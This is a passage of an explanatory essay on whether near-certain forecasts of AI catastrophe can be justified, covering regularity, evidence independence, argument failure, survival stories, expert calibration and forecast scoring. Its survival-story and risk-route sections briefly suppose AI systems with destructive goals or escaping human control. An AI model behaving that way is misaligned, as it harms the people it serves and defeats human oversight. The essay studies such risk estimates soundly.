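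Hájek finds it more plausible to count a proposition as possible if the person assigning the probability hasn't ruled it out, and Easwaran uses a similar definition. On this reading, regularity is a much weaker requirement than Cromwell's rule. It forbids anyone to assign survival a probability of zero while still regarding it as possible, but it allows a fanatic who has ruled out survival to assign it zero.

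Even the weaker requirement is hard to meet when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Suppose someone throws a dart at a line one metre long, and every stretch of a given length is equally likely to be hit. The chance of hitting a particular point must be smaller than the chance of hitting the centimetre around it, which is 1%, or the millimetre around it, which is 0.1%. The same is true of every shorter stretch, so the chance of hitting the point is below every positive number. Zero is the only ordinary number that fits, even though the dart must land on some point.

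Lindley had already allowed for this case. For quantities that vary continuously, he required only that the probability density never be zero, so that every stretch of the line, however short, has a probability above zero. Real measurements can only locate a dart within a stretch, so this version still lets people learn from any result they could observe.

An endless run of heads from a fair coin raises the same difficulty. The chance of *n* heads in a row is 1/2ⁿ, and the chance that the run never ends is smaller than that for every *n*. Similarly, if the risk of catastrophe is 1% every year for ever, surviving for ever is like an endless run of heads from a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. The chance of surviving for ever is zero, and the chance of a catastrophe at some time is 100%, even though surviving for ever is logically possible. A forecast with no deadline can therefore legitimately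 be 100%, as long as it is conditional on the risk never falling. Anyone who gives some probability to the risk shrinking fast enough, as in Richard Garwin's calculation, ends up below 100% overall.

#### Infinitely small probabilities

The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to save regularity with infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had shown in the 1960s how to include them in a consistent number system, the hyperreals. A point on the line, or an endless run of heads, could then have an infinitesimal probability instead of zero.

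Timothy Williamson's answer, which Easwaran recounts, uses two fair coins. Somebody tosses the first once a second for ever, and tosses the second in the same way but starting one second later. Let *x* be the probability that the first coin always lands heads. The second coin makes the same kind of endless run, so its probability of always landing heads should also be *x*. But its tosses happen at the same moments as all the first coin's tosses after the opening one, so those later tosses should have probability *x* of all being heads as well. For the first coin to land heads every time, its opening toss must be heads and so must all the later ones:

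$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}x$$

Only zero satisfies this equation, even if infinitesimals are allowed. A defender of infinitesimals has to deny that two of these runs are equally probable. Ruth Weintraub denies this, but then the probability of a run of heads depends on when it starts.

Hájek describes a wider arms race, in which defenders of regularity add more numbers and opponents respond with a larger set of possibilities. For example, if someone throws the dart at a line made up of hyperreal points, the probability of hitting one point must be smaller than every infinitesimal too. Pruss (2012), in *Cardinality and Bayesian regularity*, argues from the sizes of infinite sets that for every number system, some set of possibilities is too large. Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, replies that nobody has to choose the numbers first, because for any set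 of possibilities, some system of hyperreals can give each possibility a positive probability. Hájek regards this as a considerable departure from standard probability theory, which fixes the range of probabilities before anyone applies it.

Easwaran also objects to infinitesimals because nothing in anyone's brain or behaviour could make their credence one particular infinitesimal instead of another half its size. He prefers to keep a probability of zero for the single point on the line and record separately that the point is possible, either in the list of possibilities or in the conditional probabilities. However, Thong (2025) proves in *Not staying regular?* that four claims are jointly inconsistent, one of which is that credences are ordinary numbers supplemented in roughly this way. Defenders of such views therefore have to give up at least one of the four.

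Hájek would also make conditional probabilities basic, but he thinks decision theory needs repair too. Suppose one option pays a million dollars if the dart lands exactly on the midpoint, and the other always pays nothing. Both have an expected value of zero, but the first can turn out better and can't turn out worse, so Hájek would choose it.

None of this makes 100% acceptable for a forecast with a deadline. "AI kills most people by 2060" has two possible answers, true and false, and neither is a single point on a continuous line. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that endless coin tosses don't come up in scientific practice. He argues that the related cases that do come up can be handled with ordinary probabilities that preserve "enough" regularity.

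Greco's objection to regularity doesn't depend on infinity, so it applies to everyday forecasts. No human being could come close to giving a probability to every coherent hypothesis, including the hypothesis that one is a brain in a vat. People instead build a small model of the situation that leaves out nearly everything. Greco concludes that being open-minded is mostly about deciding what to include in the model. This fits with Lindley's advice to be ready to abandon a model. A forecaster can't list every way humanity might survive, but can include "something I haven't thought of" as a possibility and give it a probability above zero.

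### Certainty about the evidence

Anyone who updates by Bayes' rule breaks Cromwell's rule each time they learn something. After learning *E*, their new credence in any claim is their old credence in it given *E*. The probability of *E* given *E* is 1, so they become certain of *E*.

In the example of the old dam, the engineer went from 20% to 75% by treating the inspector's finding of seepage as certain. If the inspector later admits that it was getting dark and the water may have been rain, standard conditioning gives the engineer no way to become less sure that the dam was seeping.

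The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule that avoids this. The engineer decides how probable the seepage now is, say *q*, and takes a weighted average:

$$P_{\text{new}}(F) = q\,P(F \mid S) + (1-q)\,P(F \mid \text{not } S)$$

Here *F* is the failure of the dam and *S* is the seepage. Suppose inspectors find seepage at 60% of dams that fail within a year and 5% of dams that don't, which gives the same likelihood ratio of 12 as before. The chance of failure is then 75% with seepage and about 9.5% without it. If the engineer is 90% sure of the seepage, the new probability of failure is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 9.5%, or about 68%. If the inspector's admission lowers that 90% to 30%, the probability of failure falls to about 29%. If *q* is 100%, the rule gives 75%, so standard conditioning is a special case of Jeffrey's rule.

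Jeffrey's rule doesn't tell the engineer where the 90% should come from. As Easwaran notes, it also uses the probability of failure given seepage, so it can't handle evidence that had a probability of zero. The engineer could instead apply standard conditioning to a safer statement, "the inspector reported seepage". That leaves room for doubt about the seepage, but requires the engineer to be certain of having read the report correctly. This is harmless for most purposes. It matters more for a forecast of 99.999999%, because even a small doubt about the evidence can be larger than the one chance in 100 million of being wrong that the forecast leaves.

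### What the rule leaves open

None of these arguments applies to a probability just short of 100%. A forecaster at 99.999999% can still learn, because eight independent pieces of evidence, each ten times more probable if the catastrophe isn't coming than if it is, would bring the estimate down to 50%. The log penalty for being wrong is large but finite. The forecaster's fair price for a bet that pays $1 is $0.99999999, and the buyer could win a millionth of a cent, so the price satisfies even strict coherence.

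Such a forecast may still seem reckless, since few people would stake nearly 100 million dollars against 1 dollar on any question about the future. Williamson uses a similar bet, with torture as the penalty, to argue against treating a probability of 1 as anything less than absolute certainty. Easwaran replies that the same argument would also rule out credences slightly below 1. People are wary of enormous losses in any case, so their reluctance to bet doesn't show exactly where a credence becomes too high.

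Cromwell's rule therefore permits both 99% and 99.999999%. Lindley's probability of one in a million for the green-cheese moon was an illustration, not a minimum, so someone who puts AI catastrophe at one in 100 million also obeys the rule. A critic who thinks 99.999999% is too high has to show that the evidence is weaker than 80 decibels, or that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is too large for the estimate to be right.

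## Checking how close to one the evidence can carry an estimate

Someone who states a probability of 99% or more should be able to say what evidence supports an estimate that high. Checking this takes little more than arithmetic, and each check that comes out below 100% tends to limit how high the estimate can go.

### Counting the evidence

Going from even odds to 99.999999% requires a combined likelihood ratio of about 100 million, equivalent to eight independent pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by ten. A forecaster who starts at 1% needs a combined ratio of about 10 billion to reach the same probability. It helps to write down the starting probability and list each piece of evidence with its likelihood ratio.

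The hardest part is judging whether the items of evidence are independent. In a class for Edge (2015), a website about science and ideas, the psychologist Philip Tetlock imagines a president whose advisers have shared everything they know and all say 75%. The president should also say 75%, because the advisers are in effect one source. In the podcast interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, from 80,000 Hours, Tetlock describes advisers who all say 70% but reach it from different data, one of them from code-breaking. The president should then go higher than 70%, and by more the more diverse the advisers' evidence is.

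If the advisers' evidence were fully independent, and each had started from even odds, each 70% would count as a likelihood ratio of 7/3. Three advisers would then justify 93%, five would justify 98.6%, and 22 would justify more than 99.999999%. Few people would be that sure of something just because 22 advisers each thought it fairly likely, so nearly all of that confidence comes from the assumption of independence.

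Arguments about AI can overlap in the same way. Suppose a forecaster has eight arguments for catastrophe that each look like tenfold evidence, but all eight assume that nobody can tell what goals an advanced AI has. Suppose also that, if no catastrophe is coming, there is still a 5% chance that a mistake in this assumption would make all eight look as convincing as they do. The probability of seeing the eight arguments is at most 1 if the catastrophe is coming, and at least 0.05 if it isn't, so

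$$\text{combined likelihood ratio} \le \frac{1}{0.05} = 20$$

Starting from even odds, the forecaster can use the eight arguments to reach about 95%, not 99.999999%. A ninth argument that relies on the same assumption doesn't raise that limit. To claim a ratio of 100 million, the forecaster would have to put the chance of such a shared mistake below one in 100 million.

### Allowing for a wrong argument

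A forecaster can do the same check on the argument as a whole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The overall probability is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

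If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the overall probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The formula works in the other direction for very high estimates, as Ord and colleagues note. Suppose an argument gives AI catastrophe a probability of 99.99%, has a 90% chance of being sound, and leaves a 30% risk if it isn't. Then

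$$0.9999 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \approx 0.93$$

To reach 99% overall, the forecaster has to put the chance that the argument is wrong below about 1 in 70. To reach 99.999999%, that chance has to be below about 1 in 70 million, even if the argument itself gives 100%.

The result also depends on the 30%, the probability of catastrophe the forecaster would give after learning that the argument had failed. There's no reason it should be 50% or zero. Someone who thinks advanced AI would probably be disastrous for other reasons might say 90%, and the same calculation then gives 99%. Two people can therefore agree about the main argument and still disagree about whether 99% is too high.

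#### How often arguments are wrong

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors in its theory, model or calculations. A forecaster who is 97% sure of the theory, 95% sure that the model applies the theory adequately and 99% sure of the calculations should be about 91% sure of the argument, which is close to the 90% in the example.

An estimate can be wrong because of its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, because physicists didn't yet know about radioactivity. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium. Calculation errors are more ordinary. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British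 Medical Journal* contained an error, though most such errors are too small to overturn a conclusion.

Long arguments have more places to go wrong. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York state, some people worried that it could create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert the planet into strange matter. One influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, over a million times the reported risk.

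The argument turned out to have a gap. It relied partly on the fact that natural collisions haven't destroyed the Earth, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the problem in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. Because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, the formula needs a separate probability for the catastrophe if the argument fails.

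Physicists have stated still smaller risks. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at an Oxford conference, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ is equivalent to 400 decibels of confidence, five times as many as Yampolskiy's most extreme figure. The article objects that the chance of a mistake in the estimate is far larger than the estimate itself.

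Forecasts about superintelligence are probably less reliable than calculations about a nuclear test, since nobody has observed a superintelligence or tested a theory of one. Nobody can calculate how much less reliable they are because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a forecaster can't use a model to estimate the probability that the model is wrong. The forecaster has to guess, but even a rough guess is enough to rule out the most extreme numbers. If the risk would still be 30% were the argument for catastrophe to fail, a 5% chance of failure limits the estimate to 96.5%, and a 20% chance limits it to 86%.

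#### Adding a second argument

A forecaster can raise the limit by finding another argument that doesn't share the first one's weak points. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that both fail is 1%. With the other numbers unchanged, the estimate rises from 93% to 99.3%, and a third such argument would raise it to 99.9%.

In their 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, Mangano and Steven Giddings give three arguments, each covering the case where the one before it fails. They first argue that any tiny black holes the collider made would decay almost at once. If that's wrong, stable black holes could be dangerous only if they also shed their electric charge quickly, which known physics suggests they can't. If that's wrong too, the same kind of black hole would long ago have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still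 see.

Someone defending a 99% probability of AI catastrophe would need a similar set of arguments, and the later ones would have to hold even if the first were wrong. Five versions of the claim that AI systems will pursue unintended goals wouldn't meet that requirement, because they would all fail if that claim were wrong.

Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they're wrong and readers should take the original report at face value, the 10% chance that they're right raises the estimate from one in a billion to about one in 10 million. Doubts about their method therefore don't justify returning to the report's original figure.

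### Counting the ways to survive

An extreme estimate also has to leave almost no room for any of the ways in which things could go well. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
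- Some AI systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is doomed only if all four stories fail. "Doom" here includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues calculate its probability by multiplying the chance that the first story fails by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each chance is 90%, the probability of doom is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

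| Chance that each story fails, given earlier failures | Chance of doom |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 90% | 66% |
| 98.7% | 95% |
| 99.75% | 99% |
| 99.99999975% | 99.999999% |

A forecaster who gives each story only one chance in ten is still far from near-certainty, even though those odds sound very pessimistic. To reach 99%, the forecaster has to give each story about one chance in 400. To reach 99.999999%, each story can have only about one chance in 400 million, including the one in which governments ban the research.

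Cappelen and colleagues use the model mainly against optimists, since keeping the probability of doom below 5% also takes a lot of confidence. If each story has a 50% chance, the probability of doom is already above 6%. They also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%, and calculate a probability of doom between 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be about 32% (0.75⁴). Small slips like this make a one-in-a-million chance of error implausible.

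#### When the failures go together

The phrase "given earlier failures" matters because one cause can defeat several stories. Suppose it's equally likely that AI is hard to control or easy to control. In the hard case, each story fails with probability 90%, and in the easy case with probability 10%. Each story, taken alone, therefore fails with probability 50%. Multiplying four 50% chances gives 6.25%, but that's the wrong calculation here, because the first failure is itself a sign that the problem is hard. The right answer is

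$$0.5 \times 0.9^4 + 0.5 \times 0.1^4 \approx 0.33$$

A critic who multiplies separate probabilities without this adjustment can make doom look far too unlikely.

Correlation between the failures can raise the estimate only so far, because the chance that all four stories fail can't exceed the chance that the most promising one fails. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of banning the research and keeping the ban in force can't put doom above 95%. For an estimate of 99%, no story can have more than a 1% chance of succeeding.

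The list of survival stories may also be incomplete, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest that a reader could add an option for others. A fifth story with a 10% chance would lower the probability of doom from 66% to 59%.

Paul Ehrlich's famine forecasts show the danger of leaving this option out. The Atlantic's *The Peculiar Blindness Of Experts* (2019) reports that Ehrlich described several scenarios for a world whose population was outgrowing its resources. About half a billion people starved in the one he called "cheerful", and he challenged readers to think of a more optimistic one. Famine on that scale never came, because farmers raised food production faster than the population grew, which none of his scenarios included.

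#### Many routes to disaster

People who expect catastrophe often argue that it could happen in many ways, and that humanity has to avoid all of them. Terrorists could misuse AI, an AI system could escape human control, or armies of such systems could fight a war. The risks from separate routes combine in the same way as yearly risks. If each route independently has a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one does is 65% with ten routes and 99% with 44.

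Neither way of counting is wrong. A long list of dangers makes it harder for any survival story to succeed, and Cappelen and colleagues allow for this. For example, they count a scientific barrier as a survival story only if it keeps AI too weak to destroy humanity, either through terrorists or by itself.

Treating the routes to catastrophe as independent is a mistake, because an enforced worldwide ban on powerful AI would close most of them at once. If such a ban has a 5% chance of happening and would make people safe, the total probability of catastrophe can't exceed 95%, even with 1,000 routes on the list. Splitting one route into several, such as replacing "misuse by terrorists" with a separate entry for each terrorist group, also shouldn't raise the total.

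### The record of near-certain judgments

The forecaster may still be overconfident about the numbers that went into the calculations. Yudkowsky has proposed testing this by imagining many claims, each as uncertain as the forecast, and asking how many would be right before the first mistake. At 99.99%, the answer should be about 10,000. The claims have to be of similar difficulty, so 10,000 statements like "Paris is in France" don't count. A fair comparison for an AI forecast would be 10,000 arguments about what other unbuilt technologies will do to the world, each as persuasive as the argument for the forecast, and it's hard to believe that only one of them would be wrong.

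Deep knowledge of a subject isn't enough to justify a near-certain estimate. In a chapter on cognitive biases, Yudkowsky imagines a substance that could explode and wreck the planet if hit by a strong radio signal. The world's leading expert on it is 99% sure that the signal would have to be above 500 terawatts. To know how much to trust that 99%, we would also need to know how often such experts are wrong when they say they're 99% sure.

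#### Experiments and experts

In 1977, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how often ordinary people are right when they say they are nearly certain. In one experiment, participants judged which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time instead of 99%. Accuracy rose to 81% at 1,000 to 1 and 87% at 10,000 to 1. At a million to 1 or more, it was 90%, so the odds should have been 9 to 1.

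These were trivia questions, and an experimenter can make people look overconfident by choosing questions with surprising answers. Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. This is probably because they find out quickly and often whether they were right, which people who forecast human extinction can't do.

Tetlock's study of political experts used questions closer to those about catastrophe. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, the study covered 82,361 predictions by 284 experts in fields such as politics, economics and journalism. About 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they called sure things didn't happen. In a Knowledge at Wharton discussion of his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock says that events the experts were 90% confident about happened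 around 70% of the time.

These figures are hard to apply to a claim of 99% or more. The basic method, described in *Expert Political Judgment*, was to rate three possible outcomes on a scale from 0 to 10. An expert who meant 97% had to choose between 9 and 10, and a 10 looks like certainty. Rounding can't explain most of the failures, though. If every expert who chose 10 had meant 95%, about 5% of the outcomes rated 10 should have failed to happen, but 27% of them did not happen.

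Critics of expertise have also overstated the study's findings. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject the claim that it showed experts to be no better than dart-throwing chimps. Events the experts called sure things did happen more often than not, and the experts' main error was in how sure they were.

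Tetlock found that the worst forecasters tended to be "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many smaller ones. Collins reports that when an outcome surprised them, foxes changed their credences by about 59% of what Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by only 19%. Some hedgehogs expect environmental collapse and others expect endless growth, so the finding applies equally to optimists and pessimists.

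#### The 2016 election

Near-certain forecasts failed publicly in 2016, when Hillary Clinton lost the US presidential election. The Huffington Post's statistical model had given her a 98% chance of winning, and a model by the Princeton neuroscientist Sam Wang had given her more than 99%. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the best political experts gave her about a 70% chance, while the most overconfident gave her 95% or 98%.

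Clinton's defeat doesn't prove that a 98% forecast of her winning was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But a 70% forecast gave her a 30% chance of losing, so her defeat was 15 times more probable under that forecast than under the 98% one. Anyone who had trusted both forecasts equally should then have favoured the 70% one by 15 to 1.

The forecasts used many of the same polls, and differed largely in how much they allowed for polls in different states being wrong together. Suppose a candidate needs to win just one of three states and has a 20% chance of losing each. If the polling errors are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.8%, so the candidate has a 99.2% chance of winning. If the same error affects all three equally, the candidate wins or loses them together, and the chance of winning is only 80%. Some models treated the errors in the state polls as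 more independent than they were.

### Where extreme probabilities are justified

A probability above 99% is sometimes justified. In a lottery where players choose six numbers out of 49, a ticket has about one chance in 14 million of winning the jackpot, so its holder can be more than 99.99999% sure of not winning it. Ord and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's remark that nobody could run lotteries if people couldn't estimate probabilities below one in a million.

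The formula for a wrong argument shows why this estimate holds up. Suppose there's a 1% chance that someone has rigged the draw. The holder still has no reason to think the cheat chose this ticket, so the chance of winning is about one in 14 million in that case too. A mistake about how the lottery works therefore hardly changes the estimate, whereas a mistake about how a superintelligent AI would behave could completely change an estimate of catastrophe.

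Astronomers can be much more than 99.9% sure of the date of the next solar eclipse because the physics they use to predict it has correctly predicted many earlier eclipses and passed many other tests. An argument about AI catastrophe could justify similar confidence if it had a comparable record of successful predictions.

*On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, a From the New World essay sceptical of AI risk, objects to people who refuse to put that risk below 1% or 5%. It argues that probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads, for example, is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it's less than one in a trillion. If that reasoning is valid, it also allows estimates very close to 100%.

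The coins also show the argument's weakness. If there is one chance in 10,000 that all 20 coins have heads on both sides, the chance of 20 heads is at least one in 10,000, about 100 times the chance calculated for fair coins. The essay attributes a related objection to the AI researcher Neel Nanda, that a person's thinking about a system is a small and fallible process, however large the system is. The essay answers that models backed by evidence deserve more trust than this allows. That's true of models that predict eclipses, but it has to be shown for each model, and neither side of the dispute about AI has a model with that much evidence behind it.

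Still, the essay is right to reject a fixed minimum. Nobody can give at least 1% to each of 200 mutually exclusive futures, because the total would be at least 200%. One commenter on the essay adds up small probabilities for several AI disasters, but wonders whether there are good arguments for each one or merely a reluctance to say zero. The same question applies to a pessimist's survival stories. A story deserves 5% if there's some reason to think it could happen, but one the forecaster invented to avoid sounding certain may deserve much less.

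Moving every confident estimate towards 50% is also an error. A traveller who lowered their confidence in each flight landing safely from 99.9% to 90% would have to expect one flight in ten to crash. When an argument turns out to be weak, the estimate should move towards what the forecaster would have believed without it, which for a plane crash is still very close to zero. If engineers have three independent sets of measurements showing that a dam is giving way, the overconfidence of political experts is a reason to recheck the instruments, but a poor reason to tell the people in the valley that the chance of failure is only 70%.

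## What a track record shows about extreme forecasts

Studies of experts show how often near-certain judgments fail in general, but a reader usually has to judge one person's forecast. That person's track record is a useful check on forecasts of elections and interest rates, but a good average score is very weak evidence about whether their 99% should have been 90% or 99.99%.

### When forecasters answer different questions

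Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with a thought experiment in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Two people each forecast many events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One, the exact forecaster, always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance gets 1%. The exact forecaster is better by construction, but the two forecast different events, so a reader can compare only their average scores. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make on the order of 100 million forecasts under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of the better average.

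The numbers are so large because the two forecasters rarely differ, and differ by little when they do. Let *ε* be the cautious forecaster's floor. It matters only for events whose true probability *p* is below *ε*. Under the Brier score, saying *ε* instead of *p* has an expected cost of (*ε* − *p*)², so the average cost over all events is

$$\int_0^{\varepsilon} (\varepsilon - p)^2\,dp = \frac{\varepsilon^3}{3}$$

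A floor of *ε* = 1% worsens the average score per forecast by about 0.0000003 under the Brier score and by about *ε*²/4, or 0.000025, under the log score. Luck moves the score on a typical question by several tenths of a point. Averaging over *N* questions divides the effect of luck by only √*N*, so halving the gap between two forecasters quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it. The number of questions needed therefore grows as *ε* shrinks, in proportion to 1/*ε*⁴ for the log score and 1/*ε*⁶ for the Brier score.

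Those formulas leave out constant factors. Including these factors gives about two billion forecasts each under the log score and two trillion under the Brier score, so Narayanan and Kapoor's figures are, if anything, too low.

They were worried about people who overestimate small risks, but the same numbers apply to a forecaster who never goes above 99%. A 99.99% forecast that a dam will fail is also a 0.01% forecast that it will hold, and both scoring rules give the two versions the same score. Replacing every event with its opposite therefore turns a 1% floor into a 99% ceiling without changing any scores.

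Exaggeration near the top can be just as hard to see. Suppose a bold forecaster rounds everything above 99% up to 100%. This worsens the average Brier score by *ε*³/3, exactly as much as stopping at 99% does. The log score detects the exaggeration much better. About one in 200 of the forecaster's 100% forecasts will be wrong, and the first failure, typically within about 20,000 forecasts overall, brings an infinite penalty.

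### When they answer the same questions

Much of the difficulty comes from giving the forecasters different questions. If they answer the same questions, luck affects both scores equally wherever the forecasters agree, and it cancels out when a reader subtracts one score from the other. Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case. The calculation below is new but keeps their other assumptions.

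Let *D* be the cautious forecaster's log penalty minus the exact forecaster's on the same question. If *p* is above *ε*, *D* is zero. If *p* is below *ε* and the event doesn't happen, *D* is about *ε* − *p*, a small win for the exact forecaster. If the event does happen, *D* is ln(*p*/*ε*), which is negative, so the cautious forecaster wins, sometimes by a lot. Over all questions, when *ε* is small, the mean and the variance of *D* happen to be nearly equal:

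$$\text{mean} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}, \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}$$

The exact forecaster has about a 95% chance of being ahead once the expected total lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

$$N\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4} = 1.645\sqrt{N\,\frac{\varepsilon^2}{4}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \approx \frac{10.8}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For the Brier score the mean is *ε*³/3 and the variance about *ε*⁴/3, which gives *N* ≈ 8.1/*ε*². So about 10/*ε*² shared questions are enough under either rule, or roughly 100,000 for a floor of 1%. (The 1.645 assumes that the total lead follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true here.)

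The choice of rule hardly matters. Among 100,000 questions, about 1,000 have a true probability below 1%. The exact forecaster expects about five of those events to happen, and the cautious forecaster expects ten. Whichever rule the reader uses, they are in effect checking whether the count is closer to five or to ten. The other 99,000 questions add nothing to this check, so 1,000 questions would be enough if all of them were about events this rare.

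| Floor, or gap between ceiling and 100% | Different questions, log score | Different questions, Brier score | Same questions, either rule | Same questions, rare events only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 billion | 2 trillion | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 20 trillion | 2 × 10¹⁸ | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10³⁶ | 10 trillion | 10 million |

Narayanan and Kapoor call systematic overestimation of rare events "simply empirically undetectable". That is right in practice if the lowest probability forecasters give is one in a million, but too strong if the lowest is 1%, because a forecasting platform could plausibly collect 1,000 shared questions about rare events.

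Their conclusion also holds for AI catastrophe for another reason, which would remain even if the forecaster had answered many more questions. They imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The record is no reason to believe the announcement, because predicting elections is too different from predicting aliens. Similarly, 1,000 well-judged forecasts of rare storms and upsets would show that someone handles small chances of those events well, but not whether the skill carries over to superintelligence.

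Real comparisons use far fewer questions. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the Peer score as 100 times the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's on the same question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a Metaculus contest, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI forecasting programs by an average of 0.26 points per question. Two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time, so the contest couldn't show which team was better overall, let alone at extreme forecasts.

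### What the scores encourage

According to Metaculus' figures, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 under the log score if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. The move raises the expected score only if the chance that the event doesn't happen is below about 1 in 250.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this imbalance inflates estimates of small risks. Forecasting 1% for a one-in-a-million event barely worsens the expected score, while forecasting zero risks the infinite penalty. A forecaster with a wide range of estimates therefore does best by reporting something near the high end. For example, someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.001% gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 5%, even though this is thousands of times the lower estimate.

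The forecaster should believe the mean, so reporting it isn't a distortion. A 10% chance of a flawed argument should count in an overall estimate for the same reason. The Brier score also rewards reporting the mean, so the unequal penalty doesn't cause the pull. Near 100%, the pull is downwards, towards the middle of the scale. Someone torn equally between 90% and 99.999999% gets the best expected score by saying about 95%.

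People who dread one terrible score may report a less extreme probability than they believe. A forecaster who believes 99% but says 97% gives up only 0.009 in expected score and cuts the worst possible penalty from 4.6 to 3.5. Honest reporting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for people who want the highest expected score, and a contest can give them other goals.

Metaculus divides tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total Peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. Squaring favours gambles, since a sure total of 100 earns a weight of 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 200 earns 20,000 on average. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper for tournaments with enough independent questions, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. In a short tournament, a forecaster who is behind could still have a reason to exaggerate.

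Most people who announce a p(doom) never enter a forecasting tournament, so their incentives are attention and reputation. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls Roger Babson, an early-20th-century economic forecaster whose methods worked poorly but who heavily advertised the forecasts that had come true. A list of successes picked by the forecaster isn't a track record, because it leaves out the failures.

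### The highest number a platform will accept

Some platforms prevent extreme forecasts. Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. The upper limit is equivalent to 30 decibels, so someone who believes 99.999999% (80 decibels) has to enter the same number as someone who believes 99.9%. The limit lowers the more confident forecaster's log score by at most 0.001 per question, but readers can't tell the two forecasters apart.

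The limits also keep one mistake from permanently ruining a forecaster's record. On Metaculus' Baseline score, a forecast of 50% earns zero and a perfect forecast would earn 100. With the limits, the best score is 99.9 and the worst is −897, so one failure at the upper limit cancels about nine successes there.

Prediction markets have different limits. On Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, a contract's price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. Some of its markets price contracts in whole cents, so the highest price below a dollar is 99 cents. Kalshi's *Fixed point migration*, a guide for programmers, describes finer steps near $0 and $1, because small price differences there represent large relative changes in probability. The finest step is a hundredth of a cent, which allows a price equivalent to 99.99%, or 40 decibels. Even then,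 the price may stay below the probability traders actually believe, because few people will tie up $99.99 for months to gain one cent when a savings account would pay more.

Manifold is a website where people trade with play money. Its *Guidance for running a market* excludes some questions from the site's rankings because they can never be resolved, or could resolve only one way. The example it gives is whether AI will kill all humans, since nobody would be left to update the scores if that happened.

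Forecasts of human extinction can be scored only if people survive, so the track records are lopsided. Someone who gives 99% to extinction by 2030 will score badly if people are still here in 2031 but can never get credit for being right, while someone who gives it 1% can only score well. Survival past the deadline is evidence against the 99% forecast. But a series of good scores for predicting survival would look the same if the risk had been high and humanity had been lucky.

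### Substitutes for a score

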